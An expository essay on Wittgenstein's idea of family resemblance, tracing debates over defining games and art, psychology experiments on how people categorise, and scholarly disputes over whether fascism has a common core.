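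McGinn, in *Against Family Resemblance*, also argues that Wittgenstein overlooked the possibility that some concepts are too basic to define. Lines can be straight, curved, open or closed, and it is hard to find a feature of this sort that they all share. McGinn thinks this is because the concept of a line is too basic to define, not because lines are linked only by overlapping similarities, and that "game" might be like this too. This shows that Wittgenstein could not infer family resemblance merely from the failure to find a definition. But McGinn cannot combine this defence with an appeal to Suits's analysis, because if Suits has analysed the concept, it is not too basic to analyse. If it *is* too basic, we have no principle to help us decide whether clock patience or idle ball-throwing is a game.

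McGinn also argues that family resemblance concepts all have something in common, namely that no common feature unites the things each one covers. So "family resemblance concept" is not itself a family resemblance concept. This is correct, and it is a problem for commentators who extend the idea to every concept, but not for Wittgenstein, who never claimed that all concepts were of this kind.

McGinn also objects to the comparison with families, which have a genetic unity that games lack. He suggests in *Family Resemblance* that Wittgenstein could equally well have compared games to musical instruments, since drums and violins are also very different in form. The choice hardly matters if Wittgenstein only wanted to illustrate overlapping similarities, but it does matter if readers take the word "family" to mean that something has already settled who belongs. McGinn notes that musical instruments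 share purposes, so his example illustrates Mandelbaum's point at least as well as Wittgenstein's.

### Art as an open concept

Philosophers of art took up this dispute because they had spent centuries trying to define art. Weitz (1956), in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics*, reviewed the main attempts. Clive Bell and Roger Fry had defined art as "significant form", meaning combinations of lines, colours and shapes that evoke a unique response. Leo Tolstoy thought art expresses emotion in a public medium. Benedetto Croce identified art with an act in the artist's mind, which leaves out the physical side of architecture. Weitz had once defended the theory that works of art are wholes with interrelated parts, but he now thought it too broad because it applies to any causal unity in nature.

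The failure of past definitions does not show that the next one will fail, so Weitz gave a further argument. When critics asked whether James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* was a novel, they had to decide whether to extend the word to a book that resembled recognised novels in some respects and differed in others. They could not settle the question by checking the book against a list of necessary features. Artists keep producing such cases. Weitz called a concept open if new cases can require such a decision, and he claimed that the inventiveness of art makes art "logically impossible" to define. We can close a concept for a special purpose, as when we limit "tragedy" to the surviving Greek tragedies, but he thought that closing "art" or "tragedy" itself would leave no room for creativity.

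Mandelbaum replied that a definition can apply to new things without changing. Someone could have defined representational painting before anyone painted a still life, and still lifes would have fitted the definition. A careful definition of art written before the camera was invented might likewise have covered photography. Photography counts as an art, he argued, because it satisfies the same interests as the other arts and we judge it by the same sorts of standards. If photographers had only ever taken passport pictures, even a believer in open concepts would not have wanted to call them artists. This is a good answer to Weitz's claim that art cannot be defined, though it does not supply a definition.

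Mandelbaum suggested that the common feature of art might lie in a relation, such as someone's having made the object for an actual or possible audience. Several philosophers pursued this idea, most famously the American George Dickie. In a 1974 version, Dickie defined a work of art as an artefact on which someone acting for the art world has conferred the status of candidate for appreciation. This explains how the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917 could be art when others exactly like it were not. But if the art world is the institution that deals in art, the definition is circular. Dickie later accepted that it was circular but argued that this was harmless. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim asked whether the art world has good reasons for conferring the status. If it does, we might be able to use those reasons to say what art is without mentioning the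 institution. If it doesn't, it is not clear why we should care about the status. *Family Resemblances, Relationalism, and the Meaning of 'Art'* disputes the widespread belief that relational definitions had answered the claim that art is an open concept.

In 2000 the British philosopher Berys Gaut proposed a "cluster account" of art, which was closer to Wittgenstein's view. He listed ten criteria, including beauty, expression of emotion, intellectual challenge, skill, membership of an established art form and the intention to make art. Anything that meets all ten is art, and so is anything that meets certain smaller combinations, but none of the ten is necessary. Stephen Davies and other critics objected that this is compatible with a definition, because a complete list of the sufficient combinations would define art, however long it was. Like a threshold definition, such a list would be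 more than wordplay. Gaut did not provide a complete list, but he needs at least part of one, because a good philosophy article can be intellectually challenging, complex, coherent and original without being a work of art. He could revise the criteria to exclude it, but if he can always do that, it is hard to see what would count against the account. Two of his criteria also mention art, so we need some idea of what art is before we can apply them.

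### What a successful definition would prove

If someone improved Suits's definition until it fitted every game and nothing else, Wittgenstein's remark in §66 that we will not see anything common to all games would be false, or at least badly misleading. But his main point, that a shared name does not guarantee a common feature, would still hold. Ridge notes that Suits denied only that "game" is a family resemblance term, not that such terms exist.

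A feature that all games share need not be the reason we call them games, any more than having kidneys is the reason we say that an animal has a heart. We can test whether it is by changing the feature, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether people still use the word. Mandelbaum's fortune-teller is such a test. She makes the same movements as a patience player but for a different purpose, and we don't call what she does a game. So purpose influences how we use the word. But the attitude that Suits describes is only part of what guides us. Mountain climbers have it, and we don't usually call climbing a game. Older children who sing ring-a-ring-a-roses seem to lack it, but we still call what they do a game.

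Theorists very often say that play, a concept related to games, is an activity people engage in for its own sake. Ridge cites a 1985 study by Smith and Vollstedt, who looked at which features ordinary speakers use when they judge that something is play. Whether the activity was done for its own sake made a negligible difference. The best guide was the presence of at least two of three other features: pretence, enjoyment and flexibility. Episodes that met this rule were play 93 per cent of the time, but they made up only 60 per cent of all episodes of play. These figures do not show how people use "game", but they do show that a feature most theorists find obvious may have little to do with how people apply a word.

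Hurka has a different aim when he says that if mountain climbing shares important features with golf and chess, we should classify it with them. He is proposing a tidier concept, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish. Such a change is justified if the new grouping explains more than the old one. Biologists could support theirs by noting that whales breathe air and suckle their young. Hurka points out that it does not matter in itself whether a ball goes into a hole, so apart from the fun, the value of golf must lie in succeeding at something difficult. This helps explain why we admire good players and why people spend years improving their swing. The explanation applies equally to mountain climbing, but hardly at all to ring-a-ring-a-roses.

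That is a good reason for a philosopher interested in achievement to adopt Suits's concept, but it does not show that English speakers meant this by "game" all along. Wittgenstein had already allowed that we can draw a new boundary for a special purpose. A nursery teacher looking for games to play with three-year-olds has no reason to use Suits's boundary, and would do better with the ordinary meaning of the word and a few examples.

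## Do people sort things by family resemblance?

Wittgenstein told his readers to look and see whether games have anything in common, but he relied only on his own examples and judgement. In the 1970s psychologists began putting such questions to large groups of people. Much of their work concerned typicality, or how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. When the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate fruits from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one), apples averaged 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, report these figures alongside ratings from 1984 that put the three fruits in the same order.

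People consider an apple a better example of a fruit than an olive. If things are fruits because they meet a definition, an olive that meets it should be just as good an example. Rosch thought family resemblance could explain why people see a difference.

### From chairs to telephones

Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, predicted that the most typical members of a category would share the most features with the other members. They chose 20 items from each of six categories, ranging from very typical to very untypical. The furniture, for example, went from a chair to a telephone, and the weapons from a gun to a screwdriver. Each of 400 psychology students received six items, one from each category, and had a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes, so 20 students described each item.

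Two judges then corrected the lists. They deleted attributes that were clearly false, and if an attribute listed for one item was obviously true of another, they added it to the other item's list. Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of items in the category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of the weights of its attributes.

Six strings of letters, which Rosch and Mervis used in a later experiment, show how this works:

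JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

J occurs in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. PHMQB scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21. The strings form a chain whose ends share no letters, and the two in the middle score highest.

The scores for everyday objects closely followed typicality. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that score and typicality rank the items in exactly the same order, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

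| Category | Correlation of score with typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapons | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Most of those shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, were also true of many things outside the category.

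When students heard about these results, they generally insisted that the members of each category *must* have many attributes in common, even if they could not name one that applied to every member. Rosch and Mervis suggested that the students were thinking of the best examples. Someone who hears "vehicle" and pictures cars, trucks and buses will find plenty that they share. This is a simpler explanation of the craving for a common feature than any Wittgenstein gave.

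The lists are weaker evidence that no common feature exists. Many people would deny that a telephone is furniture or that a lift is a vehicle, and the members of a category share less when it includes such doubtful items. The method also favours features that come to mind quickly. The judges could not add attributes of their own, so a purpose shared by all weapons would not count if nobody had written it down. What comes to mind also depends on the situation. Garbacz cites the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's example of a newspaper, which people seldom think of as flammable until they want to light a fire.

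A correlation also doesn't establish whether shared features make an item seem typical. To test this, Rosch and Mervis shuffled the letters within each string and taught 30 students to tell apart two made-up categories of these strings. Students who learned chains like the one above made an average of 2.8 errors on each of the two middle strings and 5.5 on each of the two at the ends. They also recognised the middle strings faster, even after practice, and ranked them as better examples. Strings with equal scores did not differ in these ways.

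Rosch and Mervis then taught 20 new students some of these categories alongside rival categories that used some of the same letters. Among strings with equal scores, students made 7.1 errors on those that had least in common with the rival category and 12.6 on those that had most. They also judged the first kind to be better examples. So something is typical partly because it doesn't resemble the members of other groups much, as Kuhn thought when he described a child learning about ducks and geese.

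### Better and worse odd numbers

Rosch and Mervis called their study an empirical confirmation of Wittgenstein's argument that categories do not need formal criteria. But they also tested pictures of cars, chairs and lamps, categories whose members have many attributes in common, and found that the more typical members still tended to have higher family-resemblance scores. A category can therefore have typical and atypical members whether or not all its members share an attribute.

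Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, made this point with concepts that everyone can define. They repeated Rosch's rating experiment with categories such as fruit and vehicles, and added odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to the category. In another experiment, people first said that being an odd number is not a matter of degree, but then still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

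A whole number is odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, and no odd number does this better than another. So differences in typicality do not show that a concept lacks a definition. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept may have two parts, a core that determines what belongs and a rougher procedure for recognising examples. The core of "grandmother" is being a parent's mother, but we may recognise grandmothers by their grey hair, which would make a 38-year-old grandmother seem untypical even though she fully meets the definition.

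We can't tell from the ratings whether "fruit" or "game" has a hidden definition too. Armstrong and colleagues did not think their results supported the traditional view, and argued that lists of features are generally too crude to describe the concepts in people's minds.

The same distinction makes it risky to define a category by requiring some number of its typical features. Laurence and Margolis list six features that people associate with birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. A robin has all six, but in their table a chicken has only one, laying eggs. Many bats fly, are small and eat insects, so requiring any three of the six features would admit those bats and exclude chickens.

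In another experiment, reported in *Natural categories* (1978), researchers asked thirty students directly whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then asked them again in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On intermediate items such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own minds between sessions. The paper presents this as evidence that such categories have no clear boundaries. These results are evidence of vagueness, but a vague word such as "Cockney" can still have a definition.

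### Sorting by one feature

Rosch and Mervis studied categories that people already had. Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987), in *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, wanted to know what categories people would form for themselves, and expected family resemblance to be very common. They gave students drawings of ten cartoon animals, which differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Each feature had two forms, which we can write as 1 and 0:

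1111, 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111

0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000

Each row is a family-resemblance group. Every animal in the first row has at least three 1s, but no feature is common to all five. The students had to divide the animals into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural. They could have chosen these two rows or separated the animals with four legs from those with eight.

The rows are the better choice if the goal is overall similarity. On average, an animal has 9.6 matching features with the other members of its row and 6.4 with the members of the other row, a difference of 3.2. Sorting by any single feature, such as legs, reduces the difference to 2. But all the students sorted by a single feature instead of choosing the rows.

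Medin and colleagues tried several ways to change this result. When they increased the number of features to six, 19 of 20 students still sorted by one. Telling students to use all the features had no effect. In another version, they told students that the animals belonged to two genetically related groups and asked them to think about how each feature might help an animal survive. Still, 49 of 50 students sorted by a single feature, although many also explained how other features might be useful to the animals.

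They then gave each feature three forms, so that no single feature would divide the animals in half. Fourteen of 41 students still sorted by one feature. Some put the short-tailed animals in one group and the long-tailed animals in the other, then divided the medium-tailed ones by looking for tiny differences in length. Eight students produced family-resemblance groups, but only one described a method based on family resemblance. Most of the others had started with one feature and used a second to place the remaining animals. In *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, Ahn and Medin (1989) later proposed that people first look for a defining feature and form their initial groups around it. If so, people can end up with family-resemblance groups after looking for an essence and not finding one.

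These tasks were artificial, since nobody in ordinary life has to sort ten animals into two groups of five. People also do not always look for a single feature. Medin and colleagues describe a study by Deborah Kemler Nelson in which adults who were encouraged not to analyse what they saw preferred to classify by overall similarity. In another study, kindergarten children accepted a warm place with coconut trees as an island even though it did not fit the definition. Children about four years older preferred land with water on all sides, even without coconut trees.

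Some evidence from monkeys suggests that a readiness to use one feature does not depend on language. In one experiment, humans and macaques learned to classify striped patterns that varied in the width and angle of their stripes. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* reports that humans easily learned the version with a one-feature rule, and that macaques also found this version easier. Researchers had reason to expect that macaques would find one-feature rules no easier than categories that combine features, because macaques have relatively smaller frontal cortices than humans (*Categorization*, a review of research on animals). In *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that trained monkeys could also work out a rule that kept changing, though three times more slowly than humans.

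The monkeys were learning categories that the experimenters had chosen, and looking for a useful stripe width is very different from believing that all virtues share an essence. Still, if animals without words look for simple rules, Wittgenstein cannot have been entirely right to blame our craving for generality on habits of thought that come from language and science.

### Bricks and mortar

Medin and colleagues eventually got people to sort by several features at once by giving them a reason to think the features belonged together. In one experiment, students sorted descriptions of diseases. Some symptoms always occurred together and were easy to connect, such as dizziness and earache, which an ear infection could cause. Other symptoms occurred together just as regularly but had no obvious connection, such as a sore throat and a skin rash. Of 38 students, 21 sorted by the pair that was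 easy to connect, seven by the other pair and four by a single symptom.

In another experiment, students sorted ten women by descriptions of their personalities. When the traits were unrelated, only one of 40 students formed family-resemblance groups. When all the traits had to do with being outgoing or shy, and each woman's description used different words, 10 of 14 did. A theme alone was not enough, since only four of 28 students formed such groups when Medin and colleagues told them that women with unrelated traits were either spies or truck-stop waitresses.

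Gregory Murphy and Medin had proposed an explanation in 1985, which psychologists call the theory view of concepts. On this view, people's background beliefs about how features are connected hold a concept together, rather than the number of features its members share. Medin and colleagues wrote that people who build such categories use "not only... bricks, but also mortar". Most people, for example, connect a bird's feathers, wings, eggs and nests rather than treating them as a list. They know that birds lay their eggs in nests, and that an animal needs some way to reach a nest at the top of a tree.

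The theory view helps explain why people ignore most of the countless ways in which things resemble each other. It is similar to Boyd's account, in which features cluster because some mechanism keeps them together. But Boyd was describing causes in the world, whereas Murphy and Medin were describing people's beliefs about causes, and those beliefs may be false.

This result is also less favourable to Wittgenstein than it looks. The students who grouped the outgoing women together probably thought all five were extroverts, even though four of them had one shy trait, so in the students' view the group did have something in common. Medin and colleagues similarly suggested that family resemblance on the surface may hide a deeper factor that tends to produce the visible features. People who sort by family resemblance may therefore be assuming an underlying essence.

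But they do not always need such an assumption. In a final experiment, Medin and colleagues showed 24 students cartoon animals and told them that half could fly. Nine students formed family-resemblance groups, and some said they had picked the best example and compared the others with it. Fourteen still sorted by one feature, usually because they thought it had something to do with flying.

### Learning when no relation is shared

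Many categories depend on relations rather than on the features of each thing. A barrier, for example, is something that stands between a person and a place. Jung and Hummel (2015), in *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle*, describe earlier experiments in which people had great difficulty learning such categories when no relation held for every member, and only about half of the participants succeeded. One explanation is that people learn relational categories by comparing examples and keeping whatever they have in common, a method that fails when nothing is common to all the examples.

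Jung and Hummel studied what helps, using drawings of two invented bug species, Fea and Dav. A typical Fea had a head wider and darker than its body, antennae longer than its head, and wings longer than its body. A typical Dav had all four relations reversed. Each bug that students had to classify had three relations typical of its own species and one typical of the other.

In the first experiment, 45 students learned in three groups of 15. One group learned only the names of the two species, seeing one bug at a time, and none of them reached the required accuracy. The other two groups learned to divide each species into two sub-species, within which two of the four relations were always the same. Only one student succeeded in the group that saw the bugs singly, but 12 did in the group that saw them in pairs from the same sub-species. When these students later classified new bugs as Fea or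 Dav, they were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the students who had learned only the species.

In a second experiment, with 44 students, all those who saw matched pairs learned to identify the species, even if nobody told them about the sub-species, whereas half of those who saw single bugs failed. These results show that comparison by itself helped, although Jung and Hummel say in their introduction that it did not. Learning the names of the sub-species after the species gave no further benefit. In a third experiment, students learned fastest when a perfect example of the species appeared next to each bug.

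In an earlier experiment, Jung and Hummel found a different way to help. Students saw a circle and a square, one of which was larger than the other, darker, higher up or in front. They learned much faster when asked which shape was "winning" than when asked which category the picture belonged to, although the correct answers were identical. Jung and Hummel think the students learned to count points and that the shape with more points won. This is a threshold rule, and it applies to every picture even though no single relation does.

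So people coped with the lack of a common relation by finding something else that stayed the same, either within a smaller group or in the form of a rule. Jung and Hummel suggest that we learn the word "mother" in the first way, by understanding birth mothers, adoptive mothers and so on separately before connecting them under one name. The experiments show that this way of learning works, but not that children learn "mother" like this.

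### What people have in mind and what their words mean

A typical member of a category often seems to be a good guide to the others. People are readier to conclude that geese have an unfamiliar property if they hear that sparrows have it than if they hear that penguins do. Morgan and Johansen (2021), in *Premise typicality as feature inference decision-making in perceptual categories*, investigated whether this is because sparrows are typical birds or because they are more like geese. They drew rockets that formed family-resemblance groups. A typical rocket might have a straight pipe inside it and an untypical one a curved pipe. People then had to guess which pipe was inside a third rocket, which shared three of its four visible features with each of the others. They showed no preference for the typical rocket's pipe. A typical member may therefore be a good guide only because it resembles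 more of the other members.

All of these experiments are about how people learn, judge and infer, not what their words apply to. Laurence and Margolis explain the difference with arguments that the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made in the 1970s. People once thought that evil spirits or bad blood caused smallpox. They were wrong about smallpox, so they must have been talking about the same disease as we are. If "smallpox" had meant whatever fitted their beliefs, they would have been right about an imaginary illness. A psychologist who asked them to list the attributes of smallpox would have learned a lot about their beliefs but could have been badly misled about which patients had the disease.

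Kripke and Putnam proposed instead that such a word refers to the kind of thing people had contact with when they introduced the word and went on using it. This would explain how someone who believes humans have immortal souls can disagree with someone who believes they are only collections of particles, since both are talking about human beings. Laurence and Margolis warn that philosophers disagree about how far this account extends beyond names and natural kinds. It is hard to see how it applies to "furniture". Furniture has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and if nearly everyone decided that carpets were furniture, they could hardly all be wrong. Evidence about what speakers think is therefore much more relevant to the meaning of "furniture" than to the meaning of "smallpox".

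Names of movements fall somewhere in between. People usually introduce them for particular groups at a particular time but later apply them to other groups that seem similar, so both the name's history and its users' judgements are relevant.

A theory that helps people sort things into a group doesn't show that the members really belong together. Astrology, for example, connects pride, generosity and a love of attention in people born under Leo. The theory may help a believer remember these traits and sort descriptions of people by them, but it doesn't make people born under Leo any prouder.

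## Can a political movement be defined without a common core? The case of fascism

Benito Mussolini founded the Fasci Italiani di Combattimento, or Italian Combat Leagues, in Milan on 23 March 1919. He became prime minister in October 1922 and governed until the king dismissed him in 1943. Historians writing in English usually capitalize "Fascism" when they mean his movement and regime, and use a small letter for a wider kind of politics that may also include Nazi Germany, Franco's Spain and dozens of parties that never governed.

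Nobody doubts that Italian Fascism existed, but people have argued since the 1920s about fascism as a general category. Many historians have looked for its core, the small set of beliefs that a movement supposedly cannot give up and still be the same movement. Others think that fascist movements are related only as Wittgenstein thought games are, by overlapping similarities, and a few would rather drop the general term.

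### Eco's chain

The Italian novelist and philosopher Umberto Eco, who grew up under Mussolini, argued in *Ur-Fascism* (1995) that the regime had "no quintessence". It began as a republican movement, then spent twenty years proclaiming its loyalty to the king. It promised a revolution, but conservative landowners financed it in the hope of a counter-revolution. One Fascist leader ran an art prize for propaganda, and another ran one that protected the kinds of modern art that Germany had banned. Eco thought that "the fascist game can be played in many forms", but that there was only one Nazism, because it had a complete programme and a single official style.

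He then appealed to Wittgenstein's remarks on games and imagined four political groups, each with three features:

abc, bcd, cde, def

Each group shares two features with the next. The first and third share only c, and the first and fourth share nothing. Eco wrote that a family resemblance between the first and the fourth remains, "by a sort of illusory transitivity". "Taller than" is a transitive relation because if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Clara, then Anna is taller than Clara. Resemblance isn't transitive, but it can seem to be when we move along the chain in small steps. By calling the transitivity illusory, Eco concedes that knowing about the first group may tell us nothing about the fourth, which is surprising because he is defending the general use of "fascist".

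Eco's real examples are less extreme. If you take imperialism away from fascism, he says, you still have Franco in Spain and Salazar in Portugal. If you take away colonialism, you still have the Ustashe, whom Germany and Italy put in power in Croatia in 1941. If you add a radical hatred of capitalism, you get the American poet Ezra Pound, who broadcast for Mussolini, and if you add Celtic myths and the Holy Grail, you get the Italian mystic Julius Evola.

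Eco starts from Italy each time and makes one change, so his cases do not form a chain, and none is in the position of "def". This strengthens his argument for calling Franco a fascist, because Franco's Spain then has most of the Italian features rather than none. But it makes Mussolini's regime the standard for all the others, although Eco had just described that regime as a jumble. The individual changes are debatable too. Salazar's Portugal held on to Angola and Mozambique throughout, and in 1940 Franco asked Hitler for French Morocco as one of his conditions for entering the war, so "imperialism" here can only mean actual wars of conquest.

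Eco also listed fourteen typical features of what he called Ur-Fascism, or eternal fascism. They include the cult of tradition, action for its own sake, the treatment of disagreement as treason, fear of outsiders, an appeal to a frustrated middle class, obsession with plots and contempt for the weak. He wrote that many of them contradict one another and also occur in other kinds of despotism, but that the presence of one is enough "to allow fascism to coagulate around it".

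Eco can hardly have meant his list as a threshold definition, in which any one of the fourteen features is enough to make a regime fascist. That would be far too broad, since it would admit 16,383 of the 16,384 possible combinations and exclude only the one with no features at all. Eco himself calls traditionalism "much older than fascism", and says that as far as he knows Saint Augustine was not a fascist. He also thinks that the Alleanza Nazionale, an Italian party descended from the postwar neo-fascists, has little to do with the old fascism. His word "coagulate" describes a process. A fear of plots, for example, might be the point around which the rest of fascism gathers, without itself being fascism.

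On this reading, the remark is a claim about causes, and a historian could test it by finding societies with one of the features and seeing how often the others followed. Eco did not attempt this. His list then does not define fascism, because it leaves open how many features must gather before fascism is present. *Against Ur-Fascism*, an activist essay on the website libcom, argues that his features have no centre of gravity, and that a centre would help us understand what fascism is and not just how it affects other people. This objection is fair if one wants a definition, but a list without a centre may be good enough for someone who wants early warning signs and expects many false alarms.

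### Griffin's fascist minimum

The contradictions that Eco remembered do not rule out a common core if all Fascists had the same aim. Some dreamed of ancient Rome and others of aeroplanes, but in the view of the British historian Roger Griffin they all believed that they were helping the nation to be reborn. In *The palingenetic core of generic fascist ideology*, Griffin (2003) calls this belief the "fascist minimum". In his one-sentence definition, first published in 1991, the mythic core of fascism is "a palingenetic form of populist ultra-nationalism".

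"Palingenetic" means concerned with rebirth. Griffin's fascists want a new order in which supposedly eternal virtues, such as those of Rome, return in a modern form, whereas conservatives may want to restore an old order. "Populist" means that fascists try to rouse the whole people, even if an elite has to lead it. "Ultra-nationalism" is nationalism that rejects liberalism and parliaments. This last condition excludes Charles de Gaulle, Margaret Thatcher and Boris Yeltsin, who also promised to revive their nations.

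Griffin regards everything else as a product of circumstances, including the cult of the leader, private armies, wars of expansion and state-run bodies of employers and workers. He can therefore classify a website as fascist even if no one involved wears a uniform, and he need not classify a dictatorship as fascist because it has parades and a salute. He excludes Franco's Spain, Vichy France, imperial Japan and Pinochet's Chile, as well as more recent parties such as the French Front National and the Austrian Freedom Party.

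Socrates would have recognised the form of this definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. But Griffin denies that he has found an essence. He calls his definition an ideal type, a term from the German sociologist Max Weber. An ideal type is a deliberately simplified picture that emphasises some features of many real cases and leaves out others. No real office works exactly like Weber's ideal bureaucracy, but we can learn about a real one by seeing where it departs from the ideal. Griffin says that scholars had to invent the fascist minimum rather than discover it, and that we should ask whether it is useful rather than true.

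Griffin returned to this point in his contribution to *Three Reflections on New Directions in Comparative Fascism Studies* (Griffin, Kallis and Iordachi, 2025), published in the journal *Fascism*. In 2016 a reporter asked the American politician Gary Johnson whether Donald Trump was a fascist, and Johnson replied, "It walks like a duck, quacks like a duck". Griffin objects that zoologists have an established definition of ducks, whereas "fascism" is an artificially tidy concept that scholars have made out of messy events. This objection rules out Johnson's test, but it also means that nobody can settle a dispute about fascism by citing Griffin's own definition the way one might cite a zoologist's definition of a duck.

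In the same piece, Griffin identifies the commitment to a revolutionary new national order as an "ineliminable core", a term from the British political theorist Michael Freeden. Freeden's *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996) describes an ideology as an arrangement of concepts. Its core concepts appear in every known version, as liberty does in every known liberalism. Adjacent concepts make the core's meaning more definite, so liberty paired with private property leads to different policies from liberty paired with public welfare. Peripheral concepts connect the ideology to particular times and places and are the easiest to change.

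This scheme suits fascism well. National rebirth would be the core, and coloured shirts would be at the periphery. The concepts adjacent to the nation were race in Germany, and the state and the memory of Rome in Italy. The same core could therefore lead to very different regimes. But Freeden's adjacent concepts matter more than the features Griffin calls "accidental". Biological racism is not part of the fascist minimum, yet nobody could understand what national rebirth meant to the Nazis without it. The minimum may identify the right movements but omit most of what we want to know about any one of them.

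At least one critic has accused Griffin of essentialism. He answers that the critic "should have known better", since the book says explicitly that there is no essence to find. His language makes the mistake understandable. He writes of removing contingent layers to expose an "ideological bedrock", and of what is intrinsic to fascism and hence "timeless". He also uses the ideal type to decide whether a movement is fascist, though an ideal type is normally used to measure how closely a case fits it. He judges the Front National, for example, "insufficiently" ultra-nationalist or palingenetic to be fascist, which implies a threshold that he does not specify.

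The Israeli historian Zeev Sternhell also defined fascism by its ideas, but he chose a different core. He traced it to French thinkers before 1914 who dropped the materialism from Marxism and combined what was left with nationalism. He excluded Nazism because of its biological racism. Griffin calls this exclusion idiosyncratic, but if both definitions are inventions, neither scholar can say that the other has got fascism wrong. They can only compare what the definitions help to explain. Griffin's has an advantage here, because a shared belief in national rebirth would help to explain why Italy and Germany recognised each other as allies in a common cause.

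Communist states are a harder test of Griffin's definition. Critics pointed out that communist regimes from Romania to North Korea had promised a new man and a new era, and had behaved like ultra-nationalists. Griffin replied that ultra-nationalism must be explicit in a regime's official doctrine, and theirs was Marxist internationalism. That is a reasonable condition in a definition of an ideology, although he admits he had not made it clear before. It also means that whether a regime counts as fascist depends on what it professes. In 1992 North Korea replaced Marxism-Leninism in its constitution with its own doctrine of national self-reliance, so the condition no longer excludes it as easily.

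The evidence for the core also has a weakness. Griffin drew his ideal type from hundreds of texts by Fascists, Nazis and other "putative fascist" movements, meaning movements people already suspected of being fascist. He says if he rewrote the book, he would first show how common the rebirth myth was in Italy and only then generalise. He would also have to show that the myth was less common among movements nobody calls fascist.

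Griffin (2012), in *Studying Fascism in a Postfascist Age*, reported a growing consensus that fascism is a revolutionary form of nationalism, but he described this consensus as partial, contested and largely confined to English-speaking scholars. Kallis (2020), in *Working across bounded entities*, lists critics including Kevin Passmore, who argues that such models treat as fixed concepts that were fluid in practical politics, and Michael Mann, who argues that they neglect power and organisation. Mann's objection seems the more serious, because a definition that treats organised violence as incidental describes what Fascists believed better than what made them dangerous. In 1921, for example, an Italian trade unionist was likely to encounter Fascism as armed men burning down the union's offices.

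Still, Griffin's definition has a merit that Eco's list lacks, because a movement can fail to meet it. A historian can read a party's programme and speeches and find no promise of a national rebirth.

### A word that began as a name

In 1979 the American historian Gilbert Allardyce proposed that scholars give up the general concept of fascism. "There is no such thing as fascism", he wrote, only "the men and movements that we call by that name". Marcon (2021) quotes the passage in *The Quest for Japanese Fascism*, along with Allardyce's reason, which is that only individual things are real and concepts exist only in the mind.

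This reason proves too much, because if it ruled out fascism, it would also rule out socialism, monarchy and the French Revolution. It would even rule out Italian Fascism, leaving only some millions of individual Italians. Allardyce's historical claim, that there was no fascism outside Italy, is more interesting. Griffin answers that movements in France and Britain called themselves fascist and had no trouble saying what they meant by it. This reply works well for Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists, but less well for the Nazis, who did not call themselves fascists.

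Federico Marcon, a historian of Japan at Princeton, offers a better basis for scepticism in *Historical Knowledge, Historians' Categories, and the Question of "Fascism"* (2020), which starts from the origin of the word. *Fascio* is ordinary Italian for a bundle, and Italians had long used it for political groups of all kinds. Left-wing politicians formed a Democratic Fascio in 1883, and Sicilian labourers formed *fasci* that the army suppressed in 1894. In 1917 a conservative economist founded one in parliament to change the strategy of the war. The word carried no doctrine when Mussolini chose it, and his followers acquired their doctrines later, in response to events.

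In Marcon's view this distinguishes fascism from socialism or liberalism, which were general ideas before anybody governed in their name. (He says that they had existed "for centuries", which is an exaggeration in the case of "socialism", a word of the early nineteenth century.) What people now take to be the meaning of "fascism" is, he argues, only the history of one regime. He separates four uses of the word:

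1. The proper name of Mussolini's movement, ideology and regime, from 1919 to 1945.
2. A general name that opponents used between the 1920s and the 1940s to stress what the new right-wing movements had in common. The German Marxist Clara Zetkin was using it in this way by 1923.
3. A category that scholars have applied since the 1960s to regimes of many periods and countries, whether or not those regimes used the word.
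4. An insult for anyone who seems intolerant or overbearing, common since the late 1960s.

People switch between uses of the word "fascism" without noticing. A historian may show that a regime meets a scholarly definition, and readers may then expect it to behave as Mussolini's did, or conclude that it is bad.

Marcon is right that the word "fascism" is confusing, but its origin doesn't determine whether it has a general meaning now. Vidkun Quisling was a Norwegian politician who collaborated with the German invaders in 1940. Within months "quisling" was an English word for any such collaborator, and people have used it without difficulty ever since because they could agree on what mattered about Quisling. "Fascism" is confusing because people have never agreed on what mattered about Mussolini, and they would still disagree if he had named his movement after an old idea.

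Marcon also uses general concepts. He thinks that the new right-wing movements of the 1920s and 1930s were instances of a similar phenomenon, and suggests calling it "democratic authoritarianism" because their leaders claimed to speak for the people while destroying parliaments and civil rights. He extends the term to Donald Trump's supporters and to Matteo Salvini's League in Italy, so it covers more than Griffin's "fascism" does. Marcon points out that when scholars replaced "fascism" with a Japanese word for the radical right, the new category served the same function as the old one, but the same could be said of his own category.

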